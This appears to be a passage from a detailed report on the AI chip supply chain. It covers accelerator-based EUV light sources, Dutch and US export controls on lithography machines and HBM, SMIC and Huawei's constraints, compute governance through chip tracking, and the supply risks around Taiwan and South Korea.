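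The period is the distance after which the magnet pattern repeats. K measures how strongly the magnets make the electrons wiggle, and γ is an electron's energy divided by its rest energy, 0.511 MeV (million electronvolts).

Relativity shortens the wavelength twice. To a fast electron, the period of the magnets is shorter by a factor of γ. The electron also follows close behind the light it emits, which compresses the waves by a further factor of about 2γ. The term with K accounts for the slight slowing of the electron's forward motion as it wiggles.

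With a period of 1.5 cm and K = 1, light of 13.5 nanometres requires

γ² = 1.5 cm × 1.5 / (2 × 13.5 nm) = about 830,000,

so γ is about 913 and the electrons need an energy of 913 × 0.511 = about 470 MeV.

Raising the electron energy to about 660 MeV would shorten the wavelength to 6.7 nanometres with the same magnets, whereas tin plasma sources cannot be tuned this way. However, today's mirrors are made for 13.5 nanometres, so a shorter wavelength would require new mirrors and probably new resists.

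### Why an ordinary synchrotron is too weak

Ehrlichman (2026), of the American accelerator laboratory SLAC, calculates in *Accelerator-based lithography and the Induction Storage Ring Light Source* how much useful EUV light a bend in a small ring produces. One outlet that collects light over an angle of 10 milliradians gets about 10 milliwatts. Even if mirrors could collect the light from the entire ring, the total would be only about 6 watts. ASML's strongest industrial source gives 600 watts, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

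An older German study, *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Sources for Lithography based on Synchrotron Radiation*, similarly found that small rings would give less than 50 watts in total, even with twice the current in Ehrlichman's example. Undulators make the light easier to collect, but *A synchrotron-based kilowatt-level radiation source for EUV lithograph* (2021) puts their output at only several watts.

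The power is so low because the electrons emit their light waves at random moments, and the waves partly cancel. On average, 100 electrons give 100 times the power of one. If those 100 electrons were within a small fraction of a wavelength of each other, their waves would add up and give 10,000 times the power of one. Electron bunches in a ring are usually millimetres long, about 100,000 times the wavelength of EUV light. Accelerator designers therefore try to divide the bunches into much thinner slices, called microbunches.

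### Free-electron lasers

In a free-electron laser, the light itself creates the microbunches. An accelerator sends electrons through a long undulator, where they emit a little light. The light gets ahead of them by one wavelength per undulator period. This keeps the two in step, so some electrons steadily gain energy from the light while others lose it. The faster electrons catch up with the slower ones ahead and form slices one wavelength apart. These slices emit in step, which strengthens the light, and the stronger light packs the electrons more tightly. The growth stops once the electrons' energies differ too much.

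An ordinary free-electron laser can produce EUV light, but it is poorly suited to a chip factory. In Ehrlichman's example, the laser needs about 50 metres to accelerate the electrons and another 30 metres for the undulator. It would cost more than $500 million and produce less than 400 watts of EUV light, enough for one lithography machine.

Most of the beam's energy also goes to waste. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022) describes a design by KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, with a beam of 10 milliamperes at 800 MeV, which carries 8 megawatts. The beam would produce just over 10 kilowatts of EUV light, about 0.13% of that power.

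KEK plans to recover most of the electrons' remaining energy. After the undulator, the electrons go back through the accelerator half a cycle out of step, so its fields slow them down. The energy they lose stays in the accelerator and speeds up the next electrons. The slowed electrons leave at about 10 MeV, with only 100 kilowatts of beam power.

Ehrlichman reports that KEK's 10-kilowatt source would cost $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run, while tin plasma sources would cost $80 million per kilowatt to build and $60 million per kilowatt each year to run. Per kilowatt, the accelerator would cost half as much to build and a fifteenth as much to run. The running cost for tin looks high, at $30 million a year for a 500-watt source. Electricity for such a source costs about $1 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Black and colleagues put the cost of replacing its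 mirror in the millions. The accelerator's advantage also depends on having enough lithography machines to use all 10 kilowatts.

The hardware is much less advanced than the design. KEK's small test accelerator runs at around 20 MeV and makes infrared light. Nakamura, Kato and colleagues (2024) reported progress with it but still had to improve the electron source to run steadily at 10 milliamperes. They also wanted accelerator cavities that use less power and a cheaper undulator before building a prototype.

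### Steady-state microbunching

Steady-state microbunching would keep the microbunches in a ring, so the same electrons could emit light on every turn. *Steady-State Micro-Bunching based on Transverse-Longitudinal Coupling* (2024) gives the goal as about a kilowatt of EUV light. The electron bunches would have to be nanometres long instead of millimetres, a millionfold reduction according to *Theoretical and Experimental Studies on Steady-state Microbunching* (2022).

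Deng and colleagues tested the mechanism in *Experimental demonstration of the mechanism of steady-state microbunching* (Nature, 2021). They used 250 MeV electrons in PTB's Metrology Light Source in Berlin, a ring 48 metres around. A 1,064-nanometre infrared laser gave some electrons slightly more energy and others slightly less. After one trip around the ring, these differences had gathered the electrons into microbunches. The electrons then emitted light at 532 nanometres, and its power rose with the square of the beam current, as expected when electrons emit in phase.

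The experiment confirmed the mechanism, but it did not maintain the microbunches turn after turn, and its light had a wavelength 39 times that used in EUV lithography.

Microbunching also limits the beam current, because dense bunches destroy their own microbunches. Ehrlichman puts the limit at about 500 femtocoulombs per bunch, or three million electrons. If a bunch passes every two nanoseconds, the current is 0.25 milliamperes, compared with 500 milliamperes in his example of an ordinary ring. His group is studying a ring with a continuous beam to get around this limit, but he calls microbunching that beam with a laser at EUV wavelengths "daunting".

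### What the companies and laboratories have shown

xLight has the most public support of the start-ups. It wants to build energy-recovery accelerators outside the fab and send light to up to 16 machines at once, according to xLight (2026). In June 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported that xLight was also in talks to raise $350 million from investors.

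xLight told Ehrlichman that it could deliver 2 kilowatts to each of 16 machines for 8 megawatts of electricity. That is 0.25 megawatts per kilowatt of light, while KEK expects to need 0.7. xLight also says each accelerator could make 120 kilowatts before transport losses, twelve times KEK's basic design. So far, the evidence for such numbers is mostly theoretical. In May 2026, Nguyen (2026), in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography*, offered simulations and conceptual analyses. An infrared laser at Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia has reached the 10-kilowatt class, which makes high power plausible, but nobody has shown it at 13.5 nanometres.

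Chinese laboratories are pursuing several accelerator designs, alongside a conventional prototype that uses tin plasma. *Energy Recovery Linac Based Fully Coherent Light Source* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulated output of about 100 watts at 13.5 nanometres. *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (2025) describes a ring 172 metres around that would give more than 200 watts. Both are only designs, and either would be weaker than ASML's current source. They might still be worthwhile for China, whose chipmakers cannot buy ASML's EUV machines.

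Substrate, an American start-up, wants to replace the whole lithography machine with one that uses X-rays from an accelerator, and to run its own fabs. In October 2025 it showed images of patterns with 12-nanometre features. Such images provide little information about speed, yield or whether the chips work.

IBM and a Japanese consortium tried X-ray lithography with synchrotrons in the 1980s and 1990s. They cast the shadow of a mask directly onto the wafer, so the mask's features had to be as small as the chip's, and any defect in the mask printed at full size. Conventional lithography improved and remained the industry standard. Substrate's method may avoid these problems, but the company had disclosed too little for outsiders to check.

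Other start-ups want smaller accelerators. Tau Systems uses a laser pulse to create a wave in a plasma. The wave accelerates electrons about a hundred times as strongly per metre as a conventional superconducting accelerator does. Tau's chief executive said in an interview that the company plans to replace ASML's light source with efficient X-ray lasers (cited in van Gerven, 2026, *Another contender emerges to challenge ASML’s EUV source tech*).

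| Project | Shown so far | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| xLight | Designs and simulations | Prototype in 2028, later 2 kW for each of 16 machines |
| KEK | Infrared light at about 20 MeV | 10 kW of EUV |
| Steady-state microbunching | Microbunches after one turn, light at 532 nm | About 1 kW of EUV |
| Chinese ring laser | Design | More than 200 W of EUV |
| Substrate | Company's images of 12 nm features | X-ray machines in its own fabs |
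| Tau Systems' approach | Eight hours of laser light at 420 nm, in Berkeley | Light source for chipmaking |
| Inversion Semiconductor | Concept | More than 1 kW, for one to four machines |

### How many more wafers would a stronger source print?

ASML's tin source is improving too. ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts, twice the 500 watts that Black and colleagues give for today's sources. xLight's 2,000 watts would double the power again. The table uses the earlier example of a machine that spends 9 seconds per wafer on everything except exposure.

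| Dose | 500 W | 1,000 W | 2,000 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mJ/cm² | 224 wafers an hour | 287 | 334 |
| 60 mJ/cm² | 156 | 224 | 287 |
| 90 mJ/cm² | 119 | 184 | 252 |

At the lowest dose, quadrupling the power raises output by about half. The gain over ASML's future source is only 16% at that dose but 37% at the highest, so accelerators would be most useful if finer patterns need much more light. KEK is interested in high power for the same reason. *High-power EUV free-electron laser for future lithography* (Nakamura, 2023) presents it as a way to overcome random variation in exposure.

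ASML thinks other parts of the machine will be the limit by then. *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML gives xLight basic support but argues that above 1,000 watts, speed will depend more on the moving stages and the resist. ASML has an interest in defending its own source, but the table also suggests this. In September 2026 ASML was still committed to tin, according to the headline of *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026).

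Even if xLight succeeds, it would have little effect on world supply before 2030. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, an undated slide deck by xLight's chief executive, Kelez, shows three production systems on a roadmap that ends in 2030. If each system served 16 machines and raised their output by half, the gain would equal 24 extra machines, about 3% of the roughly 730 that ASML's plans imply for the end of that year.

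Growth after 2030 would depend on how fast companies can build accelerators. Hosler (2024), in *Brighter, Sustainable Light Sources for Moore's Law*, expects the industry to build five or more a year if it adopts them. With two accelerators for every 16 lithography machines, five a year would supply 40 machines, while ASML plans to build at least 110 in 2028.

### What an accelerator cannot replace

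The chipmaker would still need a cleanroom and a lithography machine with its mirrors, masks and stages. Zeiss's mirrors have been the scarcest part of that machine, and a new light source would not increase their supply. The new source could also add work for ASML. Light from an accelerator is a narrow beam that does not fit the machine's optics, so xLight is developing equipment to reshape it. Kelez's slides also indicate that existing machines need an upgrade to use the higher power.

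Elon Musk's plans for Terafab illustrate how much the technology would still depend on ASML. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026) reports that Musk backed free-electron lasers in August with the words "FEL, FTW" ("for the win"). But Terafab is due to receive its first ASML machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026) reports third-hand that Terafab has told ASML it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. Musk would probably not need so many if a new light source could remove the bottleneck.

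### The risk of one source for many machines

A failure in a shared accelerator could stop 16 machines at once, whereas a failed tin source stops only the machine it supplies. By the earlier SemiAnalysis estimate, 16 machines would support about 24,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At $20,000 a wafer, each hour without light would delay about $660,000 of production. Hosler puts the revenue of a fab that makes 100,000 such wafers a month at up to $3 million an hour.

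IBM's X-ray ring, Helios, was available 99% of the time, according to Ehrlichman. A light source with the same availability that supplied 16 machines would be off for 88 hours a year, delaying $58 million of wafers. Sixteen separate tin sources with the same availability would lose as many machine-hours, but a fab can send wafers to another machine when one stops, which is much harder when all 16 stop together.

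xLight therefore plans two accelerators per fab. If each is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, both would be off for less than an hour a year. But a power cut or a fault in the shared optics could disable both, and light from a free-electron laser can also fluctuate. Tin sources already keep the error in the dose well below 1%. The prototype in Albany will have to match that for months at a time before a chipmaker is likely to connect a production line to it.

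## Export controls on lithography machines and memory

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy one from anyone else. The Dutch government let an export licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019 and has not issued another. The United States also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and AI chips to China. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will still produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

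### Owning a machine, servicing it and buying its chips

A company can have access to EUV lithography by owning a machine, getting ASML's help to keep one running, or buying chips that another company has printed with one. Different rules apply to each. For example, a Chinese phone maker is allowed to buy many kinds of chips that TSMC prints with EUV light, but no Chinese fab is allowed to have an EUV machine.

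The Dutch government controls exports of the lithography machines because ASML ships them from the Netherlands. Since September 2023, its Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment has required an export licence for the NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines. A year later the government added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Exports are still possible with a licence, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

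A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and recalibration for as long as it runs, so a ban on servicing could reduce the output of machines a fab already has, whereas a ban on sales stops it from adding more. The Dutch rules cover software and technical information for the controlled machines. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence.

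For memory, the American rule of December 2024 sets a limit on

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack / area of the stack.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks need a US export licence if their bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack that delivers 2.56 terabytes per second and measures about 11 by 13 mm provides about 18 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The rule also applies to Korean stacks, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. Stacks that are part of an accelerator fall under the separate rules for AI chips.

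| What a Chinese company wants | Main rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | Dutch export licence | No licence since 2019 |
| Immersion DUV machine | Dutch export licence | Sales continue, depending on model and customer |
| Servicing of DUV machines | Dutch licences, US limits on Americans' work | Still possible at many fabs |
| HBM stacks | US licence, since December 2024 | Legal supply almost closed |
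| Advanced AI chips | US licence | Few legal sales |
| AI chips rented abroad | US licence for the data centre | In force since November 2026 |

### What changed in 2026

Most of the new American rules close loopholes in the old ones. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced AI chips wherever it is located. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

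Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in foreign data centres, which gives them computing power without any export to China. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites an estimate from the *South China Morning Post* that such rentals amount to about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If so, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce this year.

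In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on shipments. Chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that operate there.

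The rule also requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless its designer is on an approved list, and it leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. This addresses a known failure in 2024, when Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI.

The largest proposed change is the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill covers immersion DUV machines and gives allies 150 days to align their rules (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*). The Dutch government rejects it as a threat to Dutch sovereignty and to ASML's business (IO+, *Dutch reject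 US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Congress may not take it up until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines alone. TSMC also used only DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Printing lines narrower than about 43 nanometres with DUV takes several exposures or extra processing.

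One method prints every second line, etches the pattern into the wafer, applies a new coating and prints the lines in between. The second exposure must align with the first to within a few nanometres, or the gaps become uneven. Another method prints the lines once and deposits a thin film on both sides of each. The fab then removes the original lines, leaving the films as twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating this halves the spacing again. The films need no separate alignment, but they form only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a break.

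Patel's 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography passes, 20 of them with EUV. Replacing each EUV pass with three or four DUV passes would raise the total to between 110 and 130, and every added pass also needs coating, etching, cleaning and measurement. If 50 extra passes each ruined 0.5% of the dies, 22% would be lost, and at 1% each the loss would be 39%. SMIC's chips are less dense than TSMC's 3-nanometre chips and need fewer passes, but each extra pass still adds work and can ruin dies.

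Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's densest process in mass production has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. It expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least 2030. SMIC could reach higher densities by using more exposures, but this would slow production and cause more faults.

Huawei has already switched to smaller dies to suit SMIC. The Ascend 910C, its main accelerator of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI assumes that a 137-square-millimetre phone chip yields 70%. At the same defect density, yield would be about 18% for the larger Ascend die and 35% for the smaller one, so a wafer would give about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of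 the smaller. Actual yields are probably higher, because designers can switch off faulty parts of an AI chip and sell the rest.

### China's own lithography machines

SMIC's expansion depends on foreign DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July. China aims to make five a year, while ASML ships 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

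Its EUV programme is much further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James's August 2026 article still describes an EUV prototype that has made no chips.

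In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, which it says is 90% Chinese in origin. The source is still three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. In the earlier example, a machine with a 500-watt source exposed 224 wafers an hour. With a 15-watt source and the same optics, it would expose about 15 wafers an hour. Chinese laboratories are also designing accelerator-based sources, but any source still needs mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar judgement about the programme as a whole.

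China is therefore unlikely to print chips in volume with its own EUV machines before 2030. This forecast is less reliable because the Shenzhen prototype was secret for most of a year, and outsiders may also be slow to learn of later progress.

### Memory limits Huawei more than logic does

In 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production, with capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Even at the low yields in the die-size example, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would need only about 9,000 wafers a month, or 15% of that capacity. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips use the same lines, but SMIC could still make more Ascend dies.

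HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million foreign stacks before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year, and estimates that little of Huawei's 2026 production depends on Chinese HBM.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
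| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About two-thirds of the accelerators with HBM therefore use foreign stacks. Huawei's 950PR uses no HBM, and its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the older 910C. Huawei intends it for processing prompts, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth, and saves the HBM for chips that generate text.

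The number of smuggled stacks is the least certain part of this estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

China's main hope for HBM is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. CXMT has begun making HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Yields had reached only 20 to 30% by late October (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

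Epoch AI used these forecasts to calculate how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It measured Nvidia's advantage by multiplying each company's supply of usable HBM by the computing power its chips provide per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
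| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Memory is clearly the tighter limit in 2026. By 2028 the two limits are nearly equal, because CXMT makes more HBM while Nvidia moves to faster chips that SMIC's process cannot match. The 2028 forecast is uncertain because it depends on CXMT's plans and on a Rubin Ultra design that Nvidia keeps changing. Huawei also does better if the measure is memory bandwidth, where Nvidia's advantage in 2028 is 32-fold.

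Huawei could get more HBM by smuggling, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. In a scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles ten times its Chinese HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output is still only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### The Horinger data centre

In November, the satellite study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and only two of the other Chinese sites in the study are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

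Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment on the roofs and calculated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They then used Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation, to infer which chips the buildings held. They estimated the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

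The 7% figure comes from comparing two sites, so it is not China's share of world computing power. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Horinger is also weak evidence of what China can make by itself, because nearly all its chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea.

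Older chips also need more electricity for the same computation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the servers in use at 170 megawatts. Rubin chips using the same power would provide roughly 420,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents in eight-bit arithmetic, five to seven times as many as the current servers. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly compensate by building larger sites. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts by early 2028.

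### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls assume that a rival with more computing power can build and run stronger AI, with military and economic consequences. They argue that the controls reduce China's computing power, that China cannot make up the loss by other means, and that the delay is worth the drawbacks.

There is good evidence for a reduction. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that Huawei is falling further behind and points out that its main chip for 2026 is less powerful than the one before it. The newer chip is less powerful because it has smaller dies and slower memory. Huawei also used TSMC's dies and Korean HBM whenever it could get them, which suggests that Chinese parts were worse or scarcer.

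Supporters of the controls have a weaker case on whether China can make up the loss. If the estimate of rented capacity is right, foreign data centres have offset much of the shortfall. Nobody yet knows how well the November rule will work. The Horinger chips, obtained through early gaps in the controls, also supplied a large data centre for years afterwards.

Supporters add that during a shortage, each accelerator exported to China means one fewer at home, but this is true only if both chips need the same scarce part. The H200, an older Nvidia chip often proposed for export, has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so two H200s use about as much memory as one Rubin. If memory is the limit, and memory makers can switch their lines from HBM3E to HBM4, exporting two H200s means making one fewer Rubin, which has more than four times their combined arithmetic speed. But the H200's logic dies come from TSMC's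 5-nanometre family, so if 3-nanometre wafers are the limit, exporting H200s does not reduce Rubin production.

If ASML could not sell DUV lithography machines to China, chipmakers elsewhere might buy some of them and expand sooner. But they would need finished cleanrooms, and many will not open until 2027 or 2028.

### The case against

Critics say that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Chinese chipmakers who cannot buy foreign products have to buy Chinese ones, even bad ones. That gives Chinese suppliers revenue and practice, which help them improve, while foreign suppliers lose sales that would have paid for research. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. He is not neutral, since ASML would lose about a fifth of its sales if it lost China altogether.

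CXMT's HBM supports the critics' reasoning. With a yield of 20 to 30%, it would struggle to compete with Korean HBM in an open market, and Hess links CXMT's decision to produce it with China's memory shortage. Nvidia has also lost most of its Chinese business. It describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market, and TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

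This argument has two weaknesses. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the Dutch stopped licensing EUV, so it would have pursued substitutes in any case. Beijing has also told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so lifting the American rules would not bring back all the lost sales.

Revenue lost to the controls also matters less during a shortage, because Nvidia, SK hynix and Micron can sell almost everything they make to other customers. In a slump, suppliers would miss Chinese orders most, and governments would find it hardest to keep the controls in place.

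Part of the disagreement is over which time horizon matters. Controls can hold China back for several years and still strengthen its industry in the long run. Under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is up to about 20 times this year's output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive will value the delay more than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

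The case for export controls is strongest for EUV machines and HBM, for which China has no good substitute yet. A ban on servicing DUV machines could have a larger immediate effect than either control, because it would affect SMIC's existing production lines. It would also disrupt production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and give Chinese fabs their strongest reason yet to buy Chinese machines.

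### Could so few suppliers make AI governable?

Some researchers propose a wider use for the concentrated supply chain: regulating AI through the chips it runs on, an approach called compute governance. They argue that advanced AI needs many accelerators, that governments can count these because they are physical objects, and that nearly all of them pass through a few factories. Governments could therefore record who has them, withhold them from dangerous projects, or enforce an agreement to slow AI development.

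Counting new chips looks feasible. TSMC knows how many it makes, and the memory makers' sales provide a check. Each Rubin accelerator needs eight stacks of HBM, so a large number of unreported accelerators would leave stacks unaccounted for. Tracking chips after the sale is harder. One proposal is for a chip to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. This only works if the owner cannot copy the chip's secret key to another device.

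An agreed halt in production would have a large effect because so much of the world's computing power is new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the last year's sales make up 60% of everything ever sold, and the next year's would add 150% to that total. A one-year halt would leave the world with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But existing chips would keep running, and developers could keep improving their software.

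Past export controls show several ways such a system could fail. Chinese companies bought millions of HBM stacks before the rule took effect. Huawei obtained TSMC wafers through another company, and customers could rent chips without moving them across a border. In each case the factories were few and well known, but the seller or regulator did not know, or did not control, who would end up using the chips.

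Satellites can help find large sites, as at Horinger, but the estimate of that site's computing capacity has a fourfold range. An inspector relying on such an estimate could not tell whether a site was within a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty would also need inspections or sales records.

The governments with power over the supply chain would also have to agree, and the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act shows that even close allies may not. A system that excludes China gives it little reason to cooperate and a strong reason to build its own factories, which other countries would not control. The supply chain's concentration is therefore most useful for a global agreement now, and becomes less useful as China's separate supply chain grows.

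### Taiwan and South Korea

The same concentration makes the supply of AI chips fragile. Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. SK hynix's and Samsung's sites at Yongin and Pyeongtaek are about 100 km from North Korea, and Micron produces some of its memory in Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan or a war there could quickly stop the supply of new accelerators. TSMC packages an accelerator about eight weeks before it ships, so shipments could continue for about two months at best. After that, the effect on growth would resemble that of an agreed halt, except that it would also disrupt ordinary electronics and nobody could decide when it ended. If South Korea's HBM were lost instead, Micron's 18% share of the HBM market would limit accelerator production, however many logic dies TSMC could make.

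Rebuilding elsewhere would take years even with unlimited money. Meeting TSMC's target for 3-nanometre wafers requires about 110 EUV machines, based on SemiAnalysis's older estimate of how much output each machine can support. ASML would take 20 months to make that many at this year's rate, and the new fabs would still need cleanrooms and trained engineers. Subsidised fabs in the United States and Japan reduce the risk only gradually, as TSMC does not expect to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona before the second half of 2027.

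Some people argue that dependence on its chips protects Taiwan, because a war would cut off everyone's supply, including China's. Export controls may weaken that protection. If China can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips, it loses less when the fabs stop, and its rivals lose more. China would still lose a great deal, since its companies buy many other chips from TSMC and sell electronics to the countries that would impose sanctions. Supply-chain data cannot show whether China's leaders weigh these losses this way.

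## Substitutes and savings: getting more AI from the same wafers

Most new fabs will produce little before late 2027, so until then AI companies have to get more from existing wafer capacity. They can take wafers that would have gone to phones and PCs, replace high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or 3-nanometre logic with something easier to get, or change their models so that each answer takes less memory. Changes to the models have saved far more than substitutes, most of which use up another scarce part or make the chips slower.

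### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 5% of the wafers to AI chips would yield about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUs. Nvidia would need almost ten months to ship 700,000 Rubins at its current rate.

Falling phone sales alone are unlikely to free a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers, because N3 chips go mainly into expensive models such as recent iPhones. Patel expects sales of cheap phones to fall most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thin margins. His analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo halve their volumes of cheap and mid-range phones. To get a quarter of the N3 wafers, AI companies would probably have to outbid Apple for wafers it still wants.

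Cheap phones do contain ordinary DRAM, so falling sales free more memory than logic. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 3.5 billion gigabytes, equal to nearly 80% of the HBM the world needs in 2026. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. The freed wafers could therefore supply only

80% / 3 = about 27%

of that HBM. The table applies the same calculation to their other scenarios.

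| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 billion GB | 3% | 11% (8% at a ratio of four) |
| 25% | 3.5 billion GB | 7% | 27% (20%) |
| 50% | 6.9 billion GB | 14% | 53% (40%) |

An extra 700,000 Rubins would need 0.2 billion gigabytes of HBM, which uses as much wafer capacity as 0.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The Vera processors beside them would need another 0.5 billion gigabytes. An 8% fall in consumer shipments would free enough capacity for both. But Chiam and colleagues think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%, so other customers have probably claimed this memory. Makers would also need extra machines to turn those wafers into HBM, and they can currently earn at least as much from ordinary server memory.

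These figures imply that consumer devices use about 28% of all DRAM. In his interview, Patel put their share of memory demand at more than half, but CSIS's estimate that data centres use about 70% of the world's memory supports the lower figure. If 28% is right, switching all the DRAM wafers used for phones and PCs to HBM would only about double the supply of HBM, and AI companies could get that increase only once.

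### Cheaper DRAM

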